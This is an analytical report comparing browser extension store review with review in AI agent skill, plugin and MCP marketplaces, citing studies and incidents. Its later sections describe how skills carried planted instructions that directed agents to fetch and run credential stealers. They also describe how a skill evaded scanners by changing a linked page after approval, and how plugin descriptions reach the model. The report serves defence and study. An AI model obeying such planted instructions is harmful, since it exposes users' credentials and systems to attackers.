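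Chrome's ban on remote code would meet the same difficulty if applied to skills. A host could usefully forbid a skill's scripts from downloading programs, since Liu and colleagues found scripts that did this. But a skill can also include instructions for the agent to open a web page and follow the steps there. The page's author then controls what the skill does, even though no program has been downloaded.

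Li and colleagues see the missing declaration as the root of the problem, even where a sandbox exists. A user can confine a PDF skill to one folder and a few websites, but because the skill never had to state what it needs, neither the user nor an auditing tool can tell whether those limits are too loose.

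## What store review caught and what it missed

Permissions cannot show what an extension does with the pages it reads, so somebody has to examine the extension itself. VeriSign never did this for ActiveX controls. Browser makers' extension stores review extensions before listing them and can remove them later.

### How Google reviews an extension

Google's *Staying Safe with Chrome Extensions* (2024) describes two checks that an extension goes through before it appears in the Chrome Web Store. Machine-learning systems look for policy violations and suspicious behaviour, and then a staff member examines the images, the description and the developer's published policies. Depending on the results, Google may study the code in more depth, so a person does not necessarily read every extension's code.

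Reading every extension in full would take a lot of work. *What is in the Chrome Web Store?* (Hsu, Tran and Fass, 2024) counted an average of 2,687 new extensions a month between July 2020 and February 2023, not including updates to existing ones.

Store policy also requires each extension to have a single purpose. This makes it harder for a developer to hide an unwanted function behind a useful one, and it gives reviewers a definite purpose to compare with the code. Every extension belongs to a developer account, so when Google finds a bad one, it can check what else that account has published.

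Google keeps checking extensions after it lists them, again with software and people. It periodically compares what an extension does with the purpose stated in its listing, and it pays outside researchers who report threats. If an extension poses a severe risk, Google removes it from the store and disables it in browsers where it is installed.

### Closing the ways around the store

Review protects only people who get their extensions from the store, and in 2013 many Windows users got theirs elsewhere. A program's installer could add a companion extension to Chrome if the user accepted a prompt. Malware bypassed the prompt and silently installed extensions that, for instance, replaced the new tab page. Chromium Blog's *Protecting Windows users from malicious extensions* (2013) called this a leading cause of complaints from Windows users.

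From 27 May 2014, Chrome on Windows accepted only extensions hosted in the Chrome Web Store. Kay (2014) warned in *Protecting Chrome users from malicious extensions* that Chrome might also disable extensions users had already installed from elsewhere, until their developers submitted them to the store. Developers could still load their own extensions for testing, and companies could install extensions on their staff's computers.

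A year later, *Continuing to protect Chrome users from malicious extensions* (Leichtling, 2015) reported that requests for help with uninstalling unwanted extensions had fallen by 75 per cent. Help requests are only a rough guide to infections, and other things may have changed during the year, but a fall that large suggests the rule worked. Google had exempted Chrome's developer channel, an early test version of the browser, and malicious software began evading the rule by switching people to that channel without their consent. Google responded by applying the rule to every Windows channel, and to Macs from July 2015.

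The 2014 rule still allowed *inline installation*, which Google had introduced in 2012. A developer could put an install button on their own website, and Chrome would fetch the extension from the store when a visitor clicked it. Store review covered the extension but not the page around the button, so a dishonest page could, for example, tell visitors that they needed the extension to watch a video.

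Google first dealt with deceptive inline installation case by case, disabling the install button for extensions whose pages misled people. User complaints fell by 65 per cent after it began doing this, according to Chromium Blog's *Further protecting users from deceptive or confusing inline installation* (2018). By January 2018, fewer than 3 per cent of extensions still used deceptive or confusing pages, but these extensions drew 90 per cent more complaints on average than the rest.

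That June Google decided to end inline installation altogether. Buttons for newly published extensions stopped working on 12 June, and Google's *Inline-installation deprecation migration FAQ* set 12 September as the date for all the others. From then on, clicking an install button took the visitor to the extension's store page.

Chromium Blog (2018) justified ending inline installation by saying that people who installed an extension from the store were significantly less likely to uninstall it or complain than people who installed it inline. People who go to the store may already know what they want, which weakens the comparison. Still, inline installation had recreated part of the problem with ActiveX prompts, because a website chose when to ask and how to explain the request. After 2018 a site could still send people to the store with a misleading explanation, but they would see the store's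 own description before they installed anything.

With both routes closed, almost every ordinary Chrome user depended on Google's review.

### Google's first three years of figures

In *Trends and Lessons from Three Years Fighting Malicious Extensions* (2015), Jagpal, Dingle and colleagues gave Google's own account of WebEval, the system it had built to identify malicious extensions. Over three years they detected 9,523 of them, nearly 10 per cent of everything developers submitted to the store. They put WebEval's detection rate at 96.5 per cent and reported that Google removed half of the malware within 25 minutes of its creation.

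Fewer than 100 malicious extensions, about 1 per cent of the total, escaped immediate detection, but they infected more than 50 million Chrome users, an average of at least half a million per extension. A reviewer who catches 99 out of 100 malicious extensions can still leave most of the people at risk unprotected if the one that gets through becomes popular.

Jagpal and colleagues found that the criminals behind malicious extensions made their money from web traffic and user tracking, rather than from email spam or bank theft as other malware writers did. This probably helped some extensions last, because users have little reason to suspect an extension that does what it promises while also selling a record of their browsing.

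Google was reporting on its own system, and nobody can calculate a detection rate for malware that nobody has identified. The same problem affects its more recent claim that in 2024 "less than 1%" of installs from the store included malware. Google could count only the malware it had found by then. One per cent of a very large number is also still large. Hsu and colleagues put the total for all extensions in the store at over 1.6 billion active users in 2023, and 1 per cent of that would be 16 million. (Installs in a year and active users are different quantities, so this gives only a sense of scale.)

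### The store from July 2020 to February 2023

Outsiders struggle to check such claims because Google does not keep a public archive of the extensions it deletes. Hsu and colleagues used ChromeStats, a service that has copied the store's listings every day since July 2020. They studied all the extensions listed up to February 2023 and tracked removals for malware and policy violations until 1 May 2023. They also obtained a list of 184 extensions in which earlier researchers had found security flaws.

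| Group | Extensions | Average users each | Users added together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed for malware | 10,426 | 27,000 | 280 million |
| Removed for breaking store policy | 15,404 | 4,000 | 63 million |
| Known to be vulnerable | 184 | 16,000 | 3 million |
| No known problem | 226,762 | 11,000 | not given |

The 280 million is a total of installations, though news reports and later papers often repeat it as a number of people. Hsu and colleagues added up the users each malicious extension had when Google removed it, so someone who had three of the extensions counts three times, and someone who had uninstalled one before its removal is not counted for it. The store's "users" are copies of Chrome that had the extension installed and had contacted Google's update servers in the previous seven days, so a person with Chrome on a laptop and an office computer may count twice.

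The total of 280 million also doesn't show how many people were harmed, so it is best read as a measure of exposure. Hsu and colleagues counted an extension as malware if Google had removed it under that label, which covers anything from stealing passwords to tracking. Some users of a password stealer may never have typed a password while it was running.

The malicious extensions stayed in the store for an average of 380 days after their last update before being removed. One, TeleApp, lasted eight and a half years. Hsu and colleagues regard 380 days as a minimum for how long the extensions were harmful, because the harmful code may have been there before the last update. The figure could also be too high for some extensions, because before Manifest V3, remotely hosted code could turn an extension malicious long after its last update.

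The average is very different from the 25 minutes that Jagpal and colleagues reported, but the two figures mostly describe different extensions. Google made half of its early detections almost at once, before many people could have installed the extensions. ChromeStats visits the store once a day, so it would miss most extensions that lasted less than an hour. Hsu and colleagues therefore mainly studied malware that had got past the first review.

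The study also relied on Google's own labels. Malware that Google had not yet found would be among the 226,762 extensions with no known problem, so the study shows how long Google took to catch the malware it found, but not how much it missed.

### Signals that users and reviewers had

Google advises people to check an extension's ratings before installing it, but Hsu and colleagues found that ratings were almost useless for spotting malware. Among extensions that had ratings, the median score was 5 out of 5 for those with no known problem and 4.997 for those Google later removed as malware. Fake reviews could explain some of this, but about half of the malicious extensions had no ratings, which suggests that few of their developers bought any. More likely, users had not noticed anything wrong.

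Permissions were somewhat more informative. Malicious extensions requested a median of four browser functions, such as access to cookies or storage, and harmless ones requested a median of one. But both groups mostly requested the same functions, so a reviewer could not have used permissions to tell them apart.

The developer's record would have been a better guide. Accounts that had published a malicious extension published almost five on average, and 30 accounts had more than 100 each. Google had removed 1,041 extensions from one developer, called http://newtabexperience.com, for containing malware, but that developer still had 434 extensions in the store on 1 May 2023.

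Many of these extensions were near copies. A developer would publish hundreds of extensions that put wallpaper in new tabs, all with the same code but each with a different theme, such as a basketball team or a pop group. Hsu and colleagues compared the code of 108,859 extensions and found 3,270 groups that shared a script. In one group of nine screenshot tools, Google removed three for policy violations in January, February and March 2023, although all nine had the same background script and none of the three had changed in the meantime. Hsu and colleagues concluded that Google was not comparing code during review.

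*Did I Vet You Before?* (2024) supports that conclusion with a different method, which also compares how extensions behave when they run. It reports that 86 per cent of the extensions that broke the store's rules closely resembled ones Google had already vetted, yet Google took months or even years to remove them. New-tab extensions made up 83 per cent of those that broke the rules.

Removing every lookalike automatically would be a mistake, though. The largest group that Hsu and colleagues found contained 1,397 extensions that shared only a few lines of code, which their developers had probably copied from a tutorial. In another case, a harmless extension had the same code as a malicious cryptocurrency wallet but lacked the permissions that the harmful part needed. Hsu and colleagues recommend only that a person look again at extensions that match, and a match is a good reason to do so.

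Review also did little about developers' honest mistakes. Half of the extensions that researchers had reported as vulnerable in 2021 were still in the store, and still vulnerable, two years later. About a third of all extensions used code libraries with known flaws. As far as Hsu and colleagues could tell, Google had no means of detecting vulnerable extensions, since its reviewers look for malware and rule violations. An extension with the kind of error that Carlini and colleagues found in 2011 will probably still pass review.

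### Extensions that Chrome removed and Edge kept

Microsoft's Edge browser is built on the same code as Chrome and can run nearly all the same extensions, but Microsoft has its own store and reviewers. *Two Heads are Better Than One*, a February 2026 workshop paper by Chaudhry, Dalla Valle and Fass, examines what happened on Edge after Google removed an extension for malware.

Chaudhry and colleagues started from 6,000 pairs of extensions that ChromeStats had matched across the Chrome and Edge stores by name, developer and description. In 79 pairs, Google had at some point removed the Chrome version as malware. The researchers then compared the code of the two versions, mostly by its structure, because developers' build tools often rename everything and make identical code look different. Where the match was nearly complete and Microsoft had never removed the Edge version, they read the code,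 installed the extension and tried to trigger the harmful behaviour.

Researchers confirmed 13 malicious extensions on Edge. Eleven were still available when the study period ended in March 2025, with almost 134,000 users between them. By then, an average of 551 days had passed since Google removed their Chrome counterparts, and some of the Edge versions had been updated since. One was advertised as a free screen recorder for "privacy-conscious users". Every two days it collected the user's Facebook cookies, which can give access to an account without the password, and sent them to an outside server.

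On 16 December 2025 Chaudhry and colleagues reported the seven extensions that were still malicious and still available. Microsoft confirmed five and removed them within a day. So Microsoft's reviewers could recognise the malware once somebody pointed it out. Google had publicly labelled the Chrome versions as malware, but neither company had a process for alerting Microsoft's reviewers to that label.

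Eleven extensions is a small number for two large stores, but it is probably an undercount. The matching relied on names and descriptions, and malicious developers were more likely than others to use different names in the two stores. The 134,000 figure, like the 280 million, comes from the store's user counts and does not show whose data the extensions took.

Google's labels are also open to question. In seven of the matched pairs, Chaudhry and colleagues could not find clearly malicious behaviour even in the version that Google had removed. They said they might have missed it, or Google might define malicious behaviour more broadly.

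### Removals without reasons, and returns

An extension's disappearance from the store is weak evidence that it was malicious. ChromeStats had records of 216,299 removed Chrome extensions, of which Google had labelled only 3 per cent as malware, 9.6 per cent as policy violations and 15.8 per cent as potentially unwanted software. Google gave no reason for the other 71.6 per cent, so an outsider could not tell whether it had removed the extension or the developer had withdrawn it. Microsoft and Mozilla, which runs the Firefox store, publish no reasons for removals.

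Extensions removed from Chrome's store sometimes return. Chaudhry and colleagues found 104 that had returned although Google had at some point labelled them as malware. Google removed and reinstated one extension several times between November 2022 and July 2024, mostly without any change to its code. It labelled that extension as malware only in March 2025, eight months after the last removal. On some days Google removed hundreds of extensions and let a similar number back shortly afterwards. The developers may have fixed a minor violation quickly, or Google may have reversed mistaken removals, which cause honest developers to lose users.

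The Urban VPN extensions recently disappeared from the store after reports that they collected people's conversations with AI chatbots, and were later relisted. A relisting can mean that the developer has removed the offending feature or now discloses it, or that the store has reversed its decision. Someone who finds the extension in the store cannot tell which of these happened, and may not know that it was ever gone.

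Reports by security companies need similar care. In April 2026 the security firm Socket reported 108 malicious Chrome extensions with about 20,000 installs in total. That is an average of fewer than 200 installs each, whereas the extensions that got past Google before 2015 averaged at least half a million users. Socket sells protection against such software, and a large number of extensions makes a better headline than a small number of users. This doesn't make its findings wrong, but the install total is an upper limit on the number of victims, and the number of extensions is hardly a guide to harm.

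### Does review raise attackers' costs?

Store review can be useful without catching everything if it makes attackers work harder for each victim, and there is some evidence that it does. When Google removes an extension, the developer loses all its users, and a replacement has to start from zero. Most extensions never attract many users, and about 64 per cent of those in the store have fewer than 100. An attacker whose extension stays in the store for only 25 minutes gains very little.

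The store also makes removal easier than it was under Authenticode. Google can remove one extension without affecting the publisher's others, and because nearly everyone gets extensions from the store, it can stop new installations immediately. The store also gives outside researchers a place to report threats. Chaudhry and colleagues reported their findings there, which ended the threat to 56,000 users of five extensions, or at least prevented new installations.

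The evidence that store review made abuse harder is weaker for persistent offenders. If a developer can lose 1,041 extensions and keep 434 others in the store, each removal must have been a small setback. Publishing another wallpaper extension takes a new picture and a new name. Google could have made this much harder by removing the developer's account, or every extension that shared the same code.

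Determined attackers can also adapt their software to what a scanner looks for, and *It's not Easy* (2025) notes that harmful extensions get past Google's vetting despite its apparently strict rules. An extension that was harmless when Google approved it may also change later. For both reasons, how quickly a store acts after somebody finds a problem matters at least as much as how strict it is at the start. Google has taken anywhere from minutes to years to act. The delays on Edge seem the least excusable, because a competitor had already done the hard part of the work by identifying the malware.

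### Skill marketplaces

OpenClaw's skill collection, ClawHub, had little review at first, and malicious skills soon appeared. In early 2026 the security vendor Koi examined 2,857 ClawHub skills and, by its own count, found 341 malicious, or 12 per cent. It later raised its count to 824 as the marketplace grew.

*Do Not Mention This to the User* gives a far lower rate for two other collections, which list skills from public GitHub repositories without vetting them. A scan of 98,380 skills flagged 4,287 as suspicious. The researchers ran these in isolated containers baited with fake credentials, then manually reviewed the 762 that behaved suspiciously. They confirmed that 157 skills were malicious, or 0.16 per cent of the total, and more than half of these came from a single source. The collections removed all 157 after the researchers reported them. This rate is not comparable with Koi's,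 because Koi looked at a different marketplace and the academic team required evidence from running a skill before counting it as malicious.

ClawHub has since added automated review. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera et al., 2026) compares the results of ClawHub's three scanners on 67,453 skills as of 31 May 2026. A language model gives each skill a final verdict based on these results and information about the skill's origin. The verdict was "malicious" for 206 skills.

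| Scanner | What it mainly examines | Flagged, of all skills | Flagged, of the 206 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | Bundled files, using many antivirus engines | 7.8% | 72.8% |
| Static analysis | Risky patterns in code and text | 6.6% | 12.6% |
| SkillSpector | Instructions and the powers a skill declares | 48.7% | 6.8% |

At least one of the three scanners flagged 35,600 skills, but 82 per cent of those were flagged by only one scanner, and all three flagged only 468. ClawHub would lose more than half of its skills if it blocked everything that any scanner flagged, but blocking only what all three flagged would let through nearly everything, including most of the 206.

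The scanners disagree partly because they look for different things. Antivirus software looks for threats such as a password stealer in a bundled file, while SkillSpector warns about skills with a lot of power, many of which are legitimate. Koc and colleagues work for OpenClaw's foundation and for NVIDIA, which makes SkillSpector, so they have an interest in presenting the disagreement as a reason to use several scanners. The main weakness, which they acknowledge, is that no person checked the verdicts in the published data, so nobody can tell from it which scanner was right.

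Skill reviewers also lack an enforced manifest to compare a skill with, and an author's good intentions do not guarantee that a skill is safe. ClawHub marked as suspicious a Roku TV remote control skill written by a known OpenClaw maintainer. The skill worked as advertised, but it could also take commands through Telegram, without clear limits on who could send them, and its description did not make that plain.

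## How approved components changed afterwards

Store review examines one version of an extension, but the user's approval carries over to later versions. Chrome updates extensions automatically, so one installed in 2018 could contain quite different code by 2024 and still have the ratings and user numbers its earlier versions earned. If an update uses only permissions the user has already granted, the user has no new permission request to judge.

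Automatic updates let developers repair flaws on the machines of people who would never look for a fix. But anyone who controls the updates can deliver harmful code just as quickly. An extension's owner may become malicious, sell the extension, or have the developer account stolen. An extension can also fetch part of its content from a server while it runs, so its behaviour can change without an update.

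### Owners who turned on their users

In December 2025 the security firm Koi described a campaign by a group it called ShadyPanda. Cybersecurity Help's *ShadyPanda malware operation infects millions through browser extensions* reports that Koi linked 145 extensions to the group since 2018, 20 for Chrome and 125 for Edge, and dated the first malicious activity to 2023. Koi put the number of users at 4.3 million.

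The total of 4.3 million users combines two operations. According to Security Boulevard's *ShadyPanda's Years-Long Browser Hack Infected 4.3 Million Users* (2025), five extensions, including Clean Master, had 300,000 users. Another five, all for Edge, had 4 million users, and one of these, WeTab, had 3 million downloads.

Infosecurity Magazine's *ShadyPanda's Seven-Year Campaign Infects 4.3M Chrome and Edge Users* reports that five ShadyPanda extensions had operated normally since 2018 until an update in mid-2024 made them download new JavaScript every hour, with no restriction on what it did. The extensions logged the websites people visited, sent out browsing histories and collected details that help identify a particular browser.

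About a year and a half passed between that update and Koi's report. Google removed the malicious Chrome extensions, but on 1 December 2025 five extensions with four million users were still collecting data, according to Information Age. Cybersecurity Help found that the Edge store still listed one with 3 million installs. Chaudhry and colleagues measured a similar gap between the two stores.

Koi believes the group published harmless extensions to win trust and exploit it later. A reviewer in 2018 could not have distinguished such a group from an honest developer, because the extensions contained nothing harmful yet. The group needed to get only one bad update past review. After that, the hourly downloads let it use its own server to change what the extensions did.

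### An extension for sale after two days

The Chrome extension QuickLens let people search for whatever was on their screen with Google Lens. John Tuckner of Annex Security found that its developer had put it up for sale on ExtensionHub, a marketplace for extensions, on 11 October 2025, two days after publishing it. The Chrome Web Store listed a new owner on 1 February 2026, and a malicious update followed on 17 February (The Hacker News, 2026).

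The update kept the search function working, so users had little reason to suspect anything. But it removed security headers, which websites use to tell browsers to block certain attacks. TechRepublic's *Chrome Extension Hijacked to Deliver Malware, Steal Crypto Wallets* adds that the extension stole data from cryptocurrency wallets and displayed ClickFix attacks, fake messages that persuade people to run a harmful command themselves. The extension had about 7,000 users and had held a "Featured" badge in the store.

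ThreatCluster's *QuickLens Chrome Extension Compromised to Steal Crypto Credentials* (2026), an automated timeline, dates the extension's removal to 28 February, 11 days after the update. That date is approximate, but CERT.at's *Tageszusammenfassung* (2026), a daily digest from Austria's computer-emergency team, listed press coverage of the compromise on 2 March, so it was discovered within 13 days of the update.

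The buyer of an extension acquires its users and the permissions they have granted. Developers can have ordinary reasons to sell, such as losing interest or being unable to afford the upkeep, but QuickLens was listed for sale after two days, which suggests that its developer built it to sell. ShotBird, a screenshot tool apparently from the same developer, had received its own "Featured" badge in January 2025 and was transferred to a new owner in February 2026.

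The QuickLens store page showed the new owner's email address 16 days before the bad update, but few people reread the page of an extension they already have. Google could have used those 16 days to review the extension again or to ask its users whether they accepted the new owner.

### A stolen developer account

Cyberhaven sells software that stops employees from sending business data to places their employer has not approved. Its Chrome extension can, for example, block an upload from an important database. On 24 December 2024 an attacker used a phishing email to gain an employee's access to the Chrome Web Store and published a malicious version of the extension, as Cyberhaven (2024) announced three days later.

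Accounts differ on what the employee did. TechRadar's *Google Chrome extensions targeted by hackers to steal user passwords* says the employee shared their credentials, while DomainTools' *Cyberhaven Breach Likely Part of a Long-Term Criminal Campaign* (2025) says they authorised a malicious third-party application. If DomainTools is right, the attacker may not have needed the password, and a stronger one would not have helped.

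The malicious code in Cyberhaven's Chrome extension was active from 1:32 UTC on 25 December to 2:50 UTC on 26 December, just over 25 hours. Only browsers that updated during those hours received it. The code could take cookies and logged-in sessions, and according to Cyberhaven's initial findings, the attacker wanted logins to social media advertising and AI platforms. Neowin's *Cyberhaven Chrome extension targeted by hack, company admits* reports the company's finding that its code-signing keys were safe. The attacker did not need them, because Chrome accepted the update from the developer's own store account.

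Cyberhaven's security team removed the malicious version of its extension within an hour of discovering it and released a clean one, according to RH-ISAC's *Cyberhaven Extension Compromise Part of Broader Campaign Affecting Multiple Chrome Extensions*. Automatic updates, which had spread the malware, could then deliver the clean version.

The same campaign hit other developers. The figure in SiliconANGLE's *Hackers compromise Chrome extensions with 400,000+ users* (2024) includes everyone who had an affected extension, so fewer people probably received the malicious code.

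The Cyberhaven attack lasted a day, compared with a year and a half for ShadyPanda's. Cyberhaven had good reason to look for the problem and the means to fix it, whereas ShadyPanda's victims depended on outsiders because the attacker owned the extensions. One case of each kind cannot establish how long such attacks usually last, but an honest owner clearly helps a great deal.

### Functions loaded from outside

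In February 2026, 30 AI-themed extensions with more than 260,000 users turned out to load their functions from outside the extension. The operator of such an extension can change what it does after a reviewer has seen it, even on the same day, without submitting a new version to the store. The date of the last update is therefore a poor guide to when the extension last changed.

Chrome bans extensions from running remote code but not from downloading data, so an extension's behaviour can still change after approval. DomainTools' *OpenAI Anti-Ads Malware* analyses ChatGPT Ad Blocker, a malicious extension created on 10 February 2026. The extension downloaded a fresh copy of a rules file on installation and every 60 minutes afterwards, bypassing the browser's cache, so the developer could change its behaviour within the hour.

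Legitimate ad blockers also have to fetch new rules, because advertisers change their addresses, so store reviewers can't simply forbid such downloads. In this case, reviewers could have read the rules file because it was public on GitHub, but most operators can keep such content on a private server.

### When agent tools change

A remote MCP server works much like those extensions, since its supplier can change the code without the host detecting it. The host could save the tool descriptions and compare them each time it connects, which would expose a rewritten description but not new code behind an old one. If a tool that looks up addresses starts saving a copy of every query, the user and the model may get the same results as before.

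Many users set the host to fetch the latest version of a local server each time it starts, so restarting the agent can bring in code that nobody has reviewed. SOCRadar warns that tools taken from shared code repositories can update silently and that some containers (packages holding a program and everything it needs) load the newest code on every restart.

Plugins in the newer sense, which bundle skills and servers, can change in the same way. Red Hat (2026) says that reinstalling a Claude Code plugin fetches whatever is then on the repository's default branch, its main line of development. One malicious change there reaches everyone who installs the plugin afterwards.

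Skills are usually static files, so a skill's text stays the same on the user's machine until the user or the host replaces it. This gives some protection to people who installed a harmless version. But two episodes from the summer of 2026 show how an attacker can get around it. One involved a link to a page that changed, and the other involved a marketplace listing whose files changed before most people installed them.

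### AIR's test with a harmless skill

On 22 June 2026 the security firm AIR reported that it had built a skill called brand-landingpage. The skill offered to make a web page for a brand with Stitch, a Google design tool. AIR meant it for people in marketing and design rather than programmers, and said the preparation took less than an hour.

To make the skill look trustworthy, AIR first proposed adding it to a GitHub collection that had 156 skills and about 36,000 stars, the site's equivalent of likes. The maintainers accepted it after a few days, according to The Hacker News (2026), and the skill benefited from the collection's reputation. AIR also ran an Instagram advertisement for it.

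The skill instructed the agent to consult an online manual and install what it needed. The manual's address looked like Google's but belonged to AIR. *Fake-Skill umgeht Scanner* explains that the address first led to the real Stitch documentation. After many people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page behind the link. AIR could then have made the agents download and run a program, but the new page collected only the user's email address.

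Every scanner that AIR tried had passed the skill, including scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA and those built into the marketplace skills.sh. The scanners analysed the submitted files, which contained no malicious code. Following the link at that stage would not have exposed the attack, because the page was still harmless. The security firm Trail of Bits had defeated several detectors in its own demonstration three weeks earlier.

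In *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, Hoppe (2026) examined the skill and the traces AIR left on GitHub. He found that each instruction in the file was sensible on its own. New software changes quickly, so a careful author might well tell the agent to trust the current manual over its own memory, to handle installation itself and never to print passwords. In this skill, those instructions let whoever controlled the page direct the agent without the user noticing much.

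AIR, which sells protection for agent add-ons, says the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some on corporate accounts. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the number to AIR, and nobody has confirmed it independently. AIR's later disclosure, *Plugin4Shell*, says the firm "seized control of over 26,000 agents", which seems to overstate a test that collected email addresses.

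The weakness does not depend on that number, though. The file passed review and did not have to change for the attack to work. Hoppe found it still available in the GitHub collection in late September 2026, three months after AIR had publicly disclosed what it was.

### The skills.sh campaign

Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes a real attack. On 2 July 2026 somebody copied the public code of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, into a GitHub account with a similar name. The copy included Paperclip's helpful skills. By 5 July these skills were listed on skills.sh, which belongs to the cloud company Vercel, and their text was still harmless.

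On 11 July the attacker added a malicious installation guide to the skills. The main instructions still described legitimate tasks and referred the agent to the guide only if it had to install or start Paperclip. The guide contained instructions to download and run a program that searched more than 100 locations for passwords, cloud credentials and similar secrets. The skills format normally allows instructions to be loaded only when they are needed, and here this also hid the harmful ones.

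The skills ranked eighth on the marketplace's trending list that day. Zenity Labs noticed them late on 1 August, three weeks after the change, and reported them. Vercel and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, removed them within 12 hours.

By then the counters for the whole family of skills showed more than 1.7 million installs, but Zenity Labs says it doesn't know how many people the attack affected. Vercel counts installs rather than people, and Zenity Labs added the counters of several skills that came from one repository and referred to one another, so somebody who installed six of them could have been counted six times. Installing a skill also did not by itself run the program. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* distinguishes installs from victims in its text, although its headline gives a figure of 1.7 million downloads.

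People who installed the skills before 11 July received clean files and would have kept them unless they updated. In ShadyPanda's campaign, by contrast, automatic updates made the extension malicious for its earliest users. The early installs on skills.sh mainly made the listing look popular to later visitors.

The same attacker also published two malicious packages on PyPI, the main public library of Python code. Researchers identified one in under two hours and the other in under an hour. They found the packages faster partly because these contained the password-stealing program itself, whereas the skills contained only instructions to fetch one. But specialists also check new PyPI packages within hours, and nobody was watching skills.sh that closely, so the three-week delay was probably avoidable.

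AIR has reported account and repository takeovers among skills too. It counted 925 skills in active use that had been hijacked from their maintainers, affecting 134,000 agents. These are the company's own figures, as in its June test.

### Pinning and its cost

The obvious defence against unwanted changes is *pinning*, which means accepting only one reviewed version of a component. Most skill and plugin developers use the version-control system Git, in which each saved state of a project is called a commit. Git identifies each commit by a SHA calculated from its contents, so changing a file produces a different SHA. A marketplace can review a plugin, record the SHA of the version it approved, and leave each agent to install exactly that version.

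A version label does not guarantee that a plugin's code stays as it was when approved. JFrog's *Stop Treating Coding Agent Plugins Like Settings* warns that a repository's owner can move a label to different code, and that a branch changes as people work on it. Pinning the plugin to a SHA keeps the code the same. It also rules out the publisher's old versions, which an Authenticode signature did not.

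Pinning would have protected a user who had reviewed the Paperclip skills on 5 July and accepted only that version. It would not have helped a newcomer who pinned the malicious version a week later. It also would not have helped anyone who used AIR's skill, because the skill's files stayed the same and only the web page changed. A host cannot pin a remote server whose code it never receives, so a company that wants a fixed version of such a tool has to run its own copy.

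The drawback of pinning is that if a component judged safe at review turns out to have a flaw, users don't get the corrected version. Someone therefore has to follow each component's security news and approve new versions, which works only if such news is published.

In 2026, the coding agent OpenCode fixed a security flaw without issuing an advisory. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Warn OpenCode Quietly Patched Critical RCE Flaw* (2026), researchers at Pillar Security found that a malicious remote MCP server could run code on a Windows user's machine while OpenCode was connecting to it. They reported the flaw in late August. OpenCode's maker, Anomaly, replied a month later that malicious MCP servers were "outside their threat model", but still fixed the flaw on 28 September. Until Pillar Security published its report on 19 October, users on older versions had no obvious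 reason to update. OpenCode is a host, not a component, but users of pinned components have the same problem when a fix isn't announced.

One compromise is to accept updates after a delay. Waiting two days would have avoided the malicious Cyberhaven version, and waiting two weeks would have avoided the QuickLens update. Neither delay would have helped against ShadyPanda. A delay works only if other people install the update first and one of them notices the problem. It also leaves known flaws open for just as long, and two weeks is a long time to wait for an urgent fix.

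### Plugin4Shell

Pinning also depends on the agent checking what it receives. On 17 September 2026, AIR disclosed Plugin4Shell, a flaw in four major coding agents: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI. Each agent requested the pinned commit but did not verify that it had received it. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository could make the request return different code, which the agent would install as the approved version.

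The attacker could be the plugin's original author or someone who had taken over its repository. Users didn't have to click anything, because Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default. When the marketplace approved a new version, the agents fetched it with the same faulty procedure, so the substitute could reach people who had installed the plugin long before. It would then run with the access of the employee using the agent.

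AIR found the flaw in May 2026, built working demonstrations against all four agents, and told the companies in June. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026) and ilSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI* report how they responded:

| Agent | Position in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fixed in version 2.1.179 |
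| Codex | Fixed in version 0.146.0 |
| GitHub Copilot | No fix |
| Gemini CLI | No fix planned; Google has deprecated it and directs users to Antigravity |

GitHub replied that its site already blocks the trick, which relies on a misleading name inside the repository. AIR objected that Copilot also accepts plugins from other sites, some of which allow such names. Both statements are true, and they suggest that the risk depends heavily on where a plugin is stored. A marketplace that accepts only GitHub repositories avoids the version of the flaw shared by Claude Code, Codex and Copilot, but not the separate one in Gemini CLI.

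AIR calls Plugin4Shell "the first supply chain vulnerability of the AI agent ecosystem". That is fair only in a narrow sense. Malicious skills had already been spreading through marketplaces for months, but a flaw in the software that agents use to install add-ons was new. AIR also describes the whole attack as "proven end to end", but it reaches this conclusion by combining its planted skill, the hijacked repositories and the demonstrations against the agents, which were separate pieces of work.

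The missing check is a simple one in which the agent compares the SHA of the plugin it downloaded with the SHA the marketplace approved, and stops if they differ. Only the agent's maker can add this check reliably, because the agent fetches the code itself. Copilot and Gemini CLI users who had followed all the advice about reviewed and pinned plugins were therefore still exposed when AIR published its findings.

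## How ChatGPT plugins put third-party text in front of the model

The code of a 2023 ChatGPT plugin stayed on the supplier's server, so the plugin could not put unapproved code on the user's machine, which Plugin4Shell let an attacker do. ChatGPT received only text from the supplier, but the model read that text in the same conversation as the user's requests.

### From the manifest to the answer

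A plugin's manifest contained two descriptions, one for people and one for the model. An invented manifest for a recipe service might look like this, with arrows added to mark the lines that the model reads:

```
{
  "schema_version": "v1",
  "name_for_human": "Recipe Box",
  "description_for_human": "Find recipes for the food you have.",
  "name_for_model": "recipe_box",                           <-- model
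  "description_for_model": "Searches recipes by ingredient. <-- model
     Use when the user asks what to cook.                   <-- model
     Give all weights in grams.",                           <-- model
  "auth": { "type": "none" },
  "api": { "type": "openapi",
           "url": "https://recipes.example/openapi.yaml" },
  "contact_email": "help@recipes.example"
}
```

The address near the end leads to the plugin's second file, the interface specification, and the model reads parts of that too. According to *Plugin creation process*, a manual from the software vendor Witivio, the description for people can be up to 100 characters long and the one for the model up to 8,000. KAYAK used the same sentence for both, but a supplier could write two different texts. Apidog, which makes developer tools, says users did not see the text that OpenAI sent to the model.

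Users could enable several plugins for one conversation, though developers reported a limit of three. ChatGPT combined each plugin's two files into one block of text for the model. In *How are the `ai-plugin.json` and OpenAPI spec converted*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, Brian found that this text resembled program code, with the supplier's descriptions beside each request and each piece of data to send. When the model filled in a request, it could add information the user had not typed, such as their country and state. The supplier's reply then became part of the conversation, and the model could call another plugin before it answered the user.

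The recipe plugin's description ends with an instruction. Its supplier presumably means it to apply to recipes, but the model reads it before the user has asked for anything and might also apply it to a question about a parcel. In the discussion under Brian's post, one developer wondered whether a plugin's description could set ChatGPT's behaviour for a whole session, so that he wouldn't have to paste in his own instructions each time.

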